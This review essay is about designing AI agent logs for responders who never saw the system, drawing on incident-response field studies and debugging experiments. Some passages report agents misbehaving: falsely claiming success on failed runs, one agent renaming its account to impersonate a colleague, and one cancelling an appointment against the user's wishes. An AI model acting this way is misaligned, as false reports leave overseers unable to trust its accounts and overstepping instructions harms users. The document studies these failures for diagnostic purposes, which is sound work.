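# Making AI agent action logs usable by responders who never saw the system

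## Agents, their logs and the responder who arrives afterwards

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, calls a tool to carry it out and reads the result, until it treats the task as finished. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and run scheduled office work. The agent's log is the stored record of a run. When a run goes wrong, somebody has to read the log to find out why. That person is often a cold responder, someone who neither built the agent nor operates it, such as an engineer on night duty who inherits an incident from another team or an outside investigator who starts work weeks later. By then the run is over and the people who know the system may be asleep or working elsewhere, so the diagnosis depends heavily on what the log contains.

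### How an agent run proceeds

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for writing software on the user's own machine. A run starts with a task, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Before calling the model, the surrounding software puts the task at the end of a much longer text. This text also contains general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, the folders it may write to, the rules for asking permission, any standing instructions from the user's configuration files, and the current working directory. Everything the model receives at a given step is called its input context.

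The model then produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to print the README file. If it requests a tool call, the surrounding software runs the command, appends the output to the input context and sends the whole context back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user, which ends the turn. That message may be a small part of what the agent produced, since the tool calls may have changed files.

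A model can take in only so much text at once. When the history grows past a set threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the list of items with a shorter one, and the run continues from there. At step 300, for example, the model may be working from a digest of the first 250 steps, so a responder who wants to know what text the model was given needs the digest as well as the original steps. Codex's digest includes an encrypted item, which a person reading the record on the user's machine cannot open.

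Engineers call the surrounding software the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews what harnesses do in current systems. A harness runs the loop and stops it at a limit on steps, time or cost. It confines the agent to a sandbox (a closed-off part of the machine), holds back some actions until a person approves them, and manages the limited space in the input context. It also writes the log and enforces permissions, which the user, the project and the organisation can each set. The same model can therefore behave differently in two projects with different settings. A responder who does not know the configuration in force during the run (the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and harness version) may blame the model for a restriction that the harness imposed.

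### Trajectory, log and summary

The trajectory is the ordered steps of one run, from the task to the last action. The log is the part of the trajectory that somebody arranged to store. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, instead uses "trajectory" as another name for the complete record. The distinction matters to a responder who never saw the system, because a step can happen without leaving a log entry. A summary is a shorter account that a person or a model makes from the log, and it leaves out more. Someone who starts from the summary can't tell from its text alone what was left out at either stage.

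Anthropic's guide also distinguishes the record from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its run by stating that it has booked the flight, but the flight is booked only if a reservation exists in the database. A responder cannot confirm this from a log that contains only the agent's own messages. They need a boundary record, which is a record made independently by the database, the operating system or another component outside the agent.

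### Logs, metrics, traces and spans

Software engineers had tools for examining running systems before agents appeared. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction to a widely used open standard, explains the main ones. A log, in the narrow sense, is a stream of timestamped messages. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of requests that fail. A span describes one operation, including its name, timing and attributes such as the address requested. A trace joins the spans from a single request. A request to load a web page, for example, may pass through a gateway, a backend service and a database. Each produces a span, and links between parent and child spans show which operation took place inside which. Log messages on their own usually lack this context.

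In an agent's trace, the run is the outermost span, with model calls and tool calls beneath it. The agent's log, in the broad sense, includes all of these. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund that several cooperating agents process. A policy agent decides that the customer is eligible and passes on a field named "reason", but the refund service expects "refund_reason_code". About a third of a second later, a second agent calls the refund service, which rejects the call because a required field is missing. The line marked as an error carries the second agent's name, although the policy agent made the mistake. A shared identifier lets a reader connect the error to that mistake. The system had also logged a warning about the mismatched fields before the call failed, so a reader who knew to look for it could have found the cause immediately.

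Observability is how well an outsider can work out a system's internal state from what the system emits. Under OpenTelemetry's definition, the outsider need not know the system's inner workings and may ask questions that nobody foresaw. OpenTelemetry considers an application properly instrumented when developers do not need to add more instrumentation to troubleshoot a problem. This standard is demanding for developers, and it is harsher for a responder who has never seen the system, because a developer can add a missing log entry and wait for the fault to recur, but the responder cannot add anything to a run that has ended.

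*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) argues that traditional observability, which tracks processor load, memory, disk and network traffic, covers the wrong things for this purpose. The operator of an agent needs what the paper calls decision lineage, a record of what the agent observed, which action it proposed, the policy decision, which tool ran and the result. Without that, an operator cannot establish what the agent did, why, or whether it had permission. Existing logging systems cover some of this, but in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

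### Four readers of the same log

A cold responder usually reads a log designed for someone else, which is part of the difficulty. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes separately what developers, operators and auditors need from an agent's records, but its list does not include the cold responder. The needs in the first three rows below follow that paper.

| Reader | When they read | What they already know | What they need |
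|---|---|---|---|
| Developer improving the agent | Between versions, across many runs | The code, the prompts and the intended behaviour | Detailed trajectories, exceptions, the state of the environment |
| Live monitor | While the agent is running | What normal operation looks like | Current signs of risk, and whether anyone has escalated the case |
| Auditor | At a review or after a complaint | The rules that applied to the agent | The origin of the data, policy versions, permissions, past decisions |
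| Cold responder | After a failure, often in a hurry | The symptom, and engineering in general | The task, the configuration, what the model received and did, what changed outside it, and what the names mean |

The developer can fill gaps in the log from memory. The developer may know, for example, that a tool named "sync" deletes old entries as well as copying new ones, but a responder new to the system will pass over the same line. The live monitor needs much less detail because it only has to decide whether to stop the run, and a few reliable signals may be enough for that.

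The auditor's needs are the closest to the responder's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of auditability, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after the run. Under its guidance, developers should record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans. These records would also help a responder. But an auditor mainly checks whether the agent followed its rules, and an agent can follow every rule and still fail at its task.

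*When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes a separate view for each role, with every view linked to the same action identifier and source record. It objects to relying on any single version because a full trajectory may expose sensitive data, and a compressed summary may omit the evidence a person needs to challenge a decision. For a responder who has never seen the system, the link matters more than the view, because they will find it hard to notice that a summary is wrong and need to be able to check it against the source record.

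### How agent failures differ from ordinary software faults

A common way to diagnose a software fault is to repeat the input and watch the fault happen again. This often fails with agents, because a language model normally selects its output partly by chance. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Yagubyan compared the sequences of tools used in each pair of runs by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.87. The arguments passed to the tools overlapped less, at 0.69, and the final texts matched exactly in under 5% of cases. Differences in the sequence of tools predicted failure, but differences in arguments did not.

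Those models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran 50 professional tasks five times under each of five agent configurations and graded each run as pass, partial or fail. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of the tasks received more than one grade. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the range was 27% to 42% for a group of models that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. These rates are rough. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied on 25% of 87 tasks in one round of repeats and on 46% of a 50-task subset in another.

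If a responder reruns an agent and it fails again, the second failure may still have a different cause from the one under investigation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency of outcome from consistency of trajectory, and notes that varying the sequence of actions changes how an agent fails. Engineers have long struggled to reproduce some faults in distributed software too, but in an agent the variation is in the component that makes the decisions.

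Ordinary software also tends to signal at least some of its faults through a crash, an error code or a timeout. An agent can make a wrong decision without triggering any of these. The survey by Wang and colleagues that supplied the refund example describes a scheduling agent whose user wants to keep an existing appointment until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot, yet every tool call can return a success code. In another example, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and every span in the trace completes normally.

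Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents report success when the environment shows failure. Across 1,730 failed customer-service runs, agents falsely reported success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, but in only 3% of the telecom failures, where a simulated user could check the state independently. Advani identified the false reports by matching phrases in the closing message, and human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The telecom figure suggests that an independent check greatly reduces false reports, but it comes from a single domain, and Advani says more such environments are needed to establish the cause.

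In production, such failures can stay hidden for a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in one personal-assistant system that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days while the automated checks reported no problem. In one of them, a logging bug stored an error page where the agent expected news, and the model turned it into a confident report about a "Hugging Face platform crisis". A person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. Wu selected only incidents with a silent phase, so the study cannot show what share of agent failures are silent, and the system's own operators classified the incidents. Still, the incidents show that a responder may have no alarm to start from, only a complaint that arrives weeks late.

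The cause may also appear in the log long before the damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A responder who read only the end of that log would see that the agent was waiting, but not that its question had gone to the wrong person.

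The same researchers analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They use "fault" for the candidate cause, "error" for the resulting deviation in the system's state, and "failure" for the point where the system breaks its specification. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation, with high confidence in fewer than half of the records, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The researchers also cite a separate study of 1,794 coding-agent runs, in which the first error also tended to come early and the symptoms much later.

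One of their findings needs no such caution because it rests on a plain text search. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Anyone who took that answer for the agent's conclusion would have started the diagnosis in the wrong place.

Anyone designing a log for a responder who never saw the system has to decide what the agent should record, summarise and flag. The choice of what to record matters because nobody can rerun the failure to collect a missing entry. A run of several hundred steps is too long to read in an emergency, but any summary may leave out the step where the fault began. Choosing what to flag is difficult because the wrong step can return a success code and look much like the steps around it.

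## Field studies of engineers diagnosing outages

Engineers have long repaired large online services that no single person fully understands. Researchers have studied this work mostly by reconstructing outages from chat messages and system records and then interviewing the people who responded. An outage on a shopping site differs from a failed agent run in many ways, but in both cases the responder knows something is wrong, has many components to suspect, and relies mainly on records to find the cause.

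### How engineers search for a cause

At 1:06 pm on 4 December 2014, during the holiday season, people began to report that the homepage of the online marketplace Etsy was showing a generic list of trending items instead of a personalised feed. Allspaw's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (2015), examined how the team responded. According to a 2020 summary of the thesis, also called *Trade-offs under pressure*, Allspaw studied eight engineers using their chat transcripts, the dashboards they opened, the alerts, the times of code changes, and interviews that used such records to prompt their memory.

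By 1:18 the team had noticed that a request that filled the homepage's sidebar had become very slow. Fourteen minutes later they had narrowed the errors to requests about one closed shop. The sidebar displayed a post from Etsy's blog that linked to that shop. The system normally cached responses to such requests, but it did not cache errors, so every page view set off a new request. The engineers considered many other explanations before reaching this one. *Whispers in Chaos* (Reed, 2018) reproduces the thesis's map of their hypotheses, which include a network change, a fault in the blog software and a change to the database.

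Allspaw identified three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that guided the search:

1. Look for a recent software change that coincides with the trouble.
2. If there is none, widen the search to anything that might contribute.
3. To choose a direction, start with the explanation that comes to mind most easily, because the symptoms match either a past failure that was hard to diagnose or a recent event.

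Other engineers also check for changes early. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) drew on interviews with eight experienced engineers and a close analysis of fifteen incidents, and it includes checking recent code changes among the standard response actions. But a history of code releases would not have explained the Etsy outage, which came from a blog post and a closed shop. An agent might likewise fail because somebody edited a web page or a price list between two runs.

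Matching symptoms to past failures is harder for responders who have never seen the system, because they don't remember any of its failures. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), citing earlier work, contrasts an engineer who recognises a type of fault and checks the likely cause directly with a newcomer who has to investigate from first principles. It likens current AI repair agents to the newcomer, because they start each incident without any history.

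In *Approaching overload*, Grayson (2019) studied four incidents at web companies. Grayson's article *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* describes two of them in detail, using chat logs and conversations with people with direct knowledge of the events. In one, a whole site slowed before dawn. Some engineers blamed the cache, a store of frequently used data, while others suspected the network but had access to few of its measurements. A network engineer with better access ruled out the cache and found that backups were filling the link between two data centres. About an hour into the incident, somebody remembered that a colleague had rerouted the backups across that link earlier in the week. The change had caused no problems until the weekly backup started.

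In the other incident, some requests disappeared without leaving errors in the usual logs. Engineers had recently added a rule that diverted a little traffic to test servers. The new rule reactivated an older one, which sent requests to a server that no longer existed. Again, a network engineer with special access found the old rule, and the team never fully agreed on why the new rule had reactivated it.

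Grayson found that responders prioritised recent changes even when the evidence may have favoured other explanations, and had much more trouble tracing changes made a week or more earlier. A list of changes limited to the day of the failure would have missed the rerouted backups. Responders also returned to hypotheses they had dropped, and wrong ideas sometimes helped them find better ones. A newcomer therefore benefits from knowing which explanations others have ruled out, and on what evidence. Chat logs show only part of this process because they leave out what engineers did or suspected but chose not to write down.

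### From the symptom to the cause

Most of these searches begin with an alert or a complaint about a symptom. Böschen (2023), in *Responding to and Learning from Distributed Incidents*, explains that engineers set up alerts for symptoms because users care about symptoms and nobody can list every possible cause in advance. An alert for "no jobs have started in the last ten minutes" fires whatever the cause, so it covers causes that nobody predicted but cannot identify which one is responsible.

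Böschen's example is an outage in the system that stores and tests Booking.com's code. Users complained that their automated jobs would not start. On the machines that run those jobs, the team found log messages that the machine was "not healthy" and would be disabled. An hour after the trouble began, everything started working again, and the team still did not know why.

The team learned what "not healthy" meant by reading the program's source code. A machine writes that message after the central server rejects three of its requests in a row, and then stops asking for work for an hour. The server had rejected the requests because the team had put it into maintenance mode for an upgrade. The machines were working, but a stranger could not have guessed that from the message. It recorded the program's conclusion without the three rejections that led to it, so the team had to infer them. An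 agent's log can have the same gap if it records that a tool is "unavailable" but omits the responses that led the agent to that judgement.

Even a familiar symptom can have several causes. *Diviner* (2026) describes a group of real incidents in systems that serve AI models that all began with a jump in rejected requests and processes that kept terminating. The cause might be a failing upstream service, test traffic, a software or configuration change, or requests in an incompatible format. Each cause required different evidence and a different remedy, so the first responder began by establishing which services, regions and time windows the problem affected.

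### Engineers who know one service and engineers who cover many

In *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*, Chan and Cooper (2020) compared responders with different kinds of knowledge. They selected 20 recent incidents at Google, read the postmortems (the reviews teams write afterwards) and the linked chat transcripts, and interviewed the first responders.

Software engineers at Google, who typically work on one product, tended to open the logs early and look for errors that could show where the failure occurred. Site reliability engineers, who are often on call for several services at once, started with general measures of health, such as error rates and response times, and looked for patterns common to many services. Often they opened the logs only if they were still unsure how to limit the damage.

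A responder who has never seen the system is closer to the reliability engineer but knows less, because reliability engineers know the general characteristics of the services they cover. Everyone interviewed began with graphs of service health, and responders typically turned to logs and traces once they knew which component was broken. This suggests that a responder new to the system needs to start with an overview that shows where to look, rather than the agent's complete trajectory.

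One engineer in the study resolved a serious outage in under 20 minutes this way. The shape of the error graph helped her narrow down the causes. A sudden step suggests something changed and stayed changed, a spike suggests a temporary event, and a slope suggests a gradual release. She had a colleague divert traffic from the unhealthy locations, and only then checked the logs and traces, where she confirmed that a new line of code was crashing the service.

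The lesson applies only partly to agents, because graphs of speed and error rates do not show an agent's silent failures. Chan and Cooper also deliberately excluded security problems and cases of incorrect data, and many agent failures resemble the incorrect-data cases. They report the difference between the two groups as a tendency, without counts, and do not say which group diagnosed outages correctly more often.

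### Why no two responders hold the same model

The STELLA report (2017) comes from SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of Etsy, IBM, the trading company IEX and Ohio State University. About 20 people met in New York during a snowstorm named Stella, and each of the three companies presented an incident it had chosen.

The report starts from the fact that nobody sees running software directly. Engineers see graphs, log entries and command output, and interpret them through a mental model, their own picture of the system's parts and how they interact. People build these models from their own work, so two engineers on the same system will have overlapping but different models. Each model also goes out of date as the system changes. One consequence, which the report calls Woods' theorem, is that the accuracy of any one person's model falls rapidly as the system becomes more complex. Despite its name,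 the theorem is a generalisation from experience, and the report gives no measurements for it.

Hochstein, a working reliability engineer, adds an organisational reason in the open letter *Dear researchers* (June 2026). Companies divide their software into services owned by different teams so that each engineer has less to understand. An incident that crosses several services then requires knowledge that no one person has.

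One of the STELLA incidents began when an engineer set out to build a single test server. The build instructions also forced the newest version of a web server program to install. An automatic update process picked up the new instructions and began installing that version on several hundred other machines, where it failed to start. The people involved had believed that installing one server could not affect the rest, and someone who read only the record of the command would probably have believed the same.

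In another incident, a server became so slow that simple typed commands took minutes. The engineers examined the server and the network but could not find the cause. The company had installed a program that recorded every command, partly to supply timelines for later reviews. A downstream logging program had stalled, so each command hung while the recorder waited to write its entry. The engineers did not consider a downstream cause until late in the response. Hochstein describes a related problem in an April 2026 outage at the social media company Bluesky, where a flood of error messages written to disk contributed to the crash. Anyone who adds detailed logging to an agent has to make sure that the agent keeps running if the log stalls.

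### The cost of bringing a newcomer up to speed

A responder can fill gaps in their understanding of the system by asking a colleague. SNAFUcatchers report that the people who could brief a newcomer are the ones working on the problem, so a briefing delays the diagnosis. But without one, the newcomer may be unable to help. An incoming expert usually needs to know what was happening just before the trouble, how it first appeared, what others have investigated, and what their attempted repairs did.

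In *The Secret Lives of SREs*, Maguire (2020) studied the mental effort of coordinating in 62 cases of incident response at four organisations over three years. Tools meant to help people coordinate could add to that effort, and putting one person in command could slow the response. For the earlier *Controlling the Cognitive Costs of Coordination During Incident Response*, Maguire (2019) spent two summers with response teams at IBM. Several hundred onlookers could follow events in a team's chat channel and anticipate when they would be needed. They could also distract the core team and drive it into private channels. Someone who later read only the main channel would miss that part of the discussion.

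Some experts follow incidents before anyone calls them, so that they need less briefing when they join. Cook and Allspaw (2021), writing with Beth Long in *On adaptive capacity in incident response*, describe a company where eight experienced engineers and managers took turns supporting difficult incidents. They were supposed to join only occasionally, but they usually monitored every incident so that they could catch up faster. First responders still put off calling them, because they were either absorbed in the problem or overconfident. A member of the group eventually wrote a program that called the expert automatically when an incident was long or severe enough.

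A good log could provide some of the briefing without taking a colleague's time. But SNAFUcatchers warn that checklists and decision trees that look clear in the office can mislead people during a real incident. Hochstein reports that newcomers face an overwhelming volume of chat messages and shared documents, and cannot tell which information is current. A summary of an agent run could cause the same confusion if it mixes what the agent believed at step 20 with what turned out to be true at step 200.

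### Acting before the cause is known

Hochstein distinguishes debugging, which aims to find the source of a problem and fix it permanently, from incident response, which aims to restore the service as soon as possible. Responders therefore reverse recent changes on much weaker evidence than someone debugging would accept. The Bluesky outage began when a new internal service sent requests that each listed 15,000 to 20,000 items. Every item opened a new connection, and the system ran out of ports, the numbered endpoints that connections use. Engineers restored the service by spreading the connections over many local addresses, a fix that one of them called "insane", and found the underlying cause afterwards.

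According to Hochstein, diagnosing an outage is hard because every minute of downtime costs money, the severity keeps changing, and the signals are ambiguous. Some errors occur even when a system is working normally, so an error seen during an incident may be unrelated to it. During the Bluesky outage, the company blamed an outside provider on its status page because an engineer had seen real but unrelated signs of data loss on the network. AI diagnosis tools add another signal to weigh. Hochstein finds that they are sometimes right and sometimes far off, and that their output gives little indication of how much to trust it. This is one engineer's account and does not measure how often the tools fail.

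A responder who acts too early can also make things worse and give later responders more to explain. In one of the Google incidents, an engineer tried to add capacity to a struggling service through a configuration change, but misunderstood the tool and removed a server instead, which raised error rates in other locations. Because the change seemed safe, the engineer did not watch its effects closely. A colleague on another team had to search the logs of several services to connect the new errors to that change.

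### How far the studies apply to agents

The samples are small. Allspaw's thesis covers one outage, the STELLA report three incidents, Grayson's study four, and Chan and Cooper's 20. The studies also overlap. Etsy belonged to the SNAFUcatchers consortium, Grayson took the four cases from the consortium's database, and Maguire worked with the consortium as a researcher, so the studies' agreement about mental models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. The companies took part voluntarily, and the STELLA incidents were ones in which the responders had prevented or limited an outage, so the report shows less about how a diagnosis goes wrong. None of the studies gave different people different records of the same failure and compared their answers.

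The services were also written by human programmers, and Böschen's team could read the source code to find the exact condition that produced a message. A responder can do the same with an agent's harness, but has no comparable text that shows why the model chose one action over another.

The biggest difference is that these responders could usually call somebody who knew the relevant part of the system. A network engineer was decisive in both incidents that Grayson describes in detail. In the *Diviner* incidents, experts joined whenever the evidence led into another service. The studies therefore show how people manage with incomplete records and a knowledgeable colleague. A cold responder who has only the log is worse off, and experiments with unfamiliar code show more accurately by how much.

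### The questions a cold responder asks

None of the studies sets out a complete list of questions for a responder who arrives cold, but together they support six.

| Question | Support from the field studies | What would answer it for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What was the system meant to do? | Böschen compares each component's behaviour with its intended behaviour | The task, and the instructions and limits in force |
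| What did it do? | Experts who join late ask how the trouble appeared and what came just before it, according to SNAFUcatchers | The steps in order, with what the model received and what each tool returned |
| What changed? | Engineers look first for recent changes, as Allspaw found, and have trouble tracing older ones, as Grayson found | Dated changes to the model, prompts, tools, permissions and data |
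| What state are things in now? | Responders at Google ask how far the damage extends and whether it could spread, according to Chan and Cooper | Boundary records of completed, partial and continuing actions |
| What is safe to do? | An engineer in Chan and Cooper's study removed a server while trying to add capacity | Which actions someone can undo, and which repairs others have tried |
| Whom to ask? | Both of Grayson's detailed cases depended on an engineer with special access | The owner of the task, the harness and each tool |

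The question about changes has the strongest support, because engineers asked it in several separate studies. The question about purpose has the weakest, because engineers responding to an outage already know what something like a homepage is for. With an agent, the purpose question comes first, because a responder who doesn't know the task can't recognise a wrong step, such as reimbursing a sightseeing tour.

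This order suits a run that has ended and is doing no further harm. If the agent is still running or its actions are still having effects, the responder has to find out the current state and a safe way to stop the damage before trying to explain what happened. Responders at Google also limit an outage before looking for its root cause.

*Hard Problems We Handle in Incidents* (Allspaw, 2021) lists what responders have to work out when they recruit help, including who has the necessary expertise or authority, how to reach them, and what they will need to know on arrival. An agent run may involve several such people, because one team may maintain the harness while other companies own the tools. The right person may also have built none of it. In Grayson's case of the slow website, the engineers who saw the symptoms needed someone who could look at the network's measurements.

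## Experiments on debugging code that someone else wrote

Experiments on debugging give some idea of what a responder who never saw the system loses by having only a log and no knowledgeable colleague to call. They concern authorship asymmetry, the gap in speed and accuracy of diagnosis between the person who made something and someone who didn't. Few experiments measure this gap directly, because most experiments on reading code give every participant the same unfamiliar program. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) checked a survey of 95 such experiments, found none that tested people on their own code, and ran one that did.

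### Self-written, generated and unseen code

The 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers. Each worked with three small Java tasks: removing the final line break from text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They produced one program without AI help and another with a language model in a chat window. For the remaining task, they only read the description. Oertel and colleagues rotated the tasks between these conditions so that an easy task would not favour one condition. Participants had to revise their programs until they passed a set of tests, and they did not know that they would later search the code for errors.

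The experimenter then planted errors in the working programs by hand. The programs still compiled, but a number might be off by one, a condition reversed or a plus sign changed to a minus. Each participant looked for the errors in the program they had written, the one they had generated, and one they had never seen, which came from a public code library or from a model. They could see the task description beside the code each time.

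| | Self-written code | Code generated with a model | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The estimated times come from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between tasks. By this estimate, an error in unseen code took about 2.7 times as long to find as one in self-written code. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but all the paper's figures support it. The difference between self-written and generated code was much smaller and only just statistically significant.

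Someone who has to explain a failure needs accuracy as much as speed. In unseen code, about one in eight of the places that participants marked as errors was correct, compared with about one in 42 in code they had written. A responder who makes the same kind of mistake with an agent's log will blame a step that worked.

The experiment probably overstates how much memory helps authors debug their own code. Because the experimenter planted the errors after the program was finished, a participant who remembered a line could notice the change without understanding the line. Participants said they found 59.3% of the errors in self-written code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% of those in generated code. Memory would be less useful for finding an author's own mistake, which would already be in the version they remember. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have partly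 measured recall, and participants searched for the errors soon after programming, while their memory was fresh.

The experiment may understate the gap in other ways. Each program was a single method, and some participants who noticed little difference in such small tasks expected a bigger difference in larger ones. Participants reading unseen code also knew exactly what it was meant to do, while a responder to a failed agent run may not know what the agent was meant to do.

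### Cognitive debt

The results for generated code are relevant to agents because a person who launches an agent has also delegated the work. Using the model cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, while the later search for errors took only 30 seconds longer, so the model saved time overall. But participants also missed more of the errors, and the harm from a missed error comes only later, when it causes a failure.

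Oertel and colleagues call this missing understanding cognitive debt, which they define as understanding a system less well than a specific task requires. Other researchers use the term for a decline in a person's skills or a team's loss of shared understanding. Under the first definition, anyone new to a system starts with cognitive debt. A person who used a model to generate code can also have it, even when the code passes its tests. Participants who kept most of the model's code and pasted much of the task description into their prompts understood the result least.

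In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users worked faster and more accurately. But they scored much lower on questions about what their code contained and how it worked, even though they could review each change and read the agent's summaries as they went.

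The students then extended their programs without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better overall, but worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of their starting programs. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. The students also had little reason to study the code, because they did not know they would be asked about it. People who launch agents at work may have just as little reason to do so until something fails.

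### Bug fixes in real projects

Outside the laboratory, people often repair code they did not write. In *Mea culpa*, Zhu and Godfrey (2021) examined 10,182 fixes of bugs confined to a single statement in 100 popular Java projects. In 44.3% of cases, the developer who fixed the bug was not the one who had introduced it. The median time from a bug's introduction to its fix was less than a day when the same developer fixed it and 148 days when someone else did.

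The time to fix a bug was counted from when the faulty code entered the project, so the 148 days include all the time before anyone noticed the bug. The two groups were also fixing different kinds of bugs. An author who is still working on a feature may test it, see a slip and correct it the same afternoon. Other people find the bugs that survive this stage, perhaps long after the author has moved on. The difference in days therefore doesn't measure how much harder diagnosis is for a non-author.

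The sizes of the changes support this explanation. A quarter of the authors' fixes were part of changes of 738 lines or more, while three quarters of the fixes by other developers were in changes of 15 lines or fewer. Zhu and Godfrey suggest that many of the authors' quick fixes are by-products of ordinary development. They identified developers by email address, so a person with two addresses could count as two people, which would inflate the share of fixes by non-authors. The study is good evidence that non-authors do much of the repair work, but the experiment by Oertel and colleagues is better evidence of the disadvantage of not having written the code.

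### How unfamiliarity changes the method

People new to a program can diagnose its faults if they have the right materials. Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, hired eleven professional engineers and one researcher to debug 27 real errors in two unfamiliar programs, each with more than 16,000 lines of code. The participants reported taking 32 minutes on average to diagnose an error. For each error, about 85% of them on average gave essentially the same explanation.

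One of the errors was in a program that searches for files. A user who asked for files less than two days old got files exactly two days old instead. The program called the same function twice. The first call read the minus sign that stands for "less than" and moved past it. This left only the number for the second call, which wrongly classified the request as "exactly two days".

The participants had the source code, a short bug report and a test that reproduced the failure. A responder to an agent failure may have no such test, because a second run can go differently. Böhme and colleagues did not compare the participants with the code's authors, so they could not measure an asymmetry between the two groups. They found that repairs were less reliable than diagnoses. Of the submitted patches, 97% passed the supplied test but only 63% were correct, and more than half of the incorrect ones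 broke something that had worked before.

Arab, Liang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 web developers with at least eight years of experience for *How Developers Choose Debugging Strategies for Challenging Web Application Defects*. Developers who know the code start from a specific hypothesis and test it. One interviewee said that to form a precise hypothesis, "you have to be very familiar with the code". In unfamiliar code, developers typically begin by reading forward from a known starting point to learn how the program is organised. Their early hypotheses are weak, so they rely more on error messages or work backwards from the symptom. Similarly, the engineers in the experiment by Böhme and colleagues most often read the code or followed its execution forward, and least often used intuition from earlier fixes.

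This change of method is a problem for anyone diagnosing an agent, because reading forward through several hundred steps takes a long time and an agent can fail without producing an error message. The interviewees considered hypothesis testing the most effective method for faults that appear only sometimes, as many agent failures do, but it depends on familiarity that a newcomer lacks. Arab and colleagues also report that many extra log messages can add to the confusion in a large, unfamiliar codebase.

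The interviewees described past work from memory, and nobody timed them. Their accounts show how people adapt to unfamiliar code, but not how often the adapted method leads them to the wrong cause.

### What an author knows

Programmers debugging their own code have at least four advantages: they remember the text, know its purpose, know which alternatives they rejected, and have a sense of where errors are likely. A log can supply some of these much more easily than others.

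An author's memory of the text is the easiest advantage to replace. For an agent run, the equivalent is knowing what happened at each step, and a complete record holds that information more reliably than a person's memory. An author may recall the relevant step at once, but a responder has to find it, so the record needs to be easy to search.

Knowledge of intent is harder to replace because it exists at several levels. A log can easily record the overall task, which would answer a responder's first question. But everyone in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues had a description of the task, and unseen code still took them far longer. The purpose of an individual line or step is often missing. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, warned that maintainers can misunderstand code when they rely on purely local clues. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026)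 says that developers who found bugs difficult because the code was undocumented were probably struggling to work out what earlier developers had intended.

A log can record who or what wrote each piece of text more dependably than it can record why an agent took each step, because the reason an agent writes down as it acts may not be what produced the action. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) compared developers who knew that a model had written some faulty code with developers who did not. The informed group did better on eight bugs, the same on three and worse on one. They paid more attention to the comments used to prompt the model, which described what the code should do. They also tended to have a higher mental workload.

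Written background has limits, however. Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, gave ten advanced students a walkthrough of an unfamiliar codebase, the criteria for a successful change and links to the relevant files. Nine still got stuck, and only four completed the change. The study did not compare them with people who had written the code, and five of the students could use ChatGPT, so the result shows only that a reasonable briefing did not make the work easy.

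Finished code seldom shows which alternatives the programmer rejected. A programmer may have tried an obvious approach and removed it because it corrupted the data, and a newcomer may then try it again. An agent's log can preserve a failed attempt because it can record the steps the agent took. It will not include alternatives the agent considered but never tried unless the model wrote them down.

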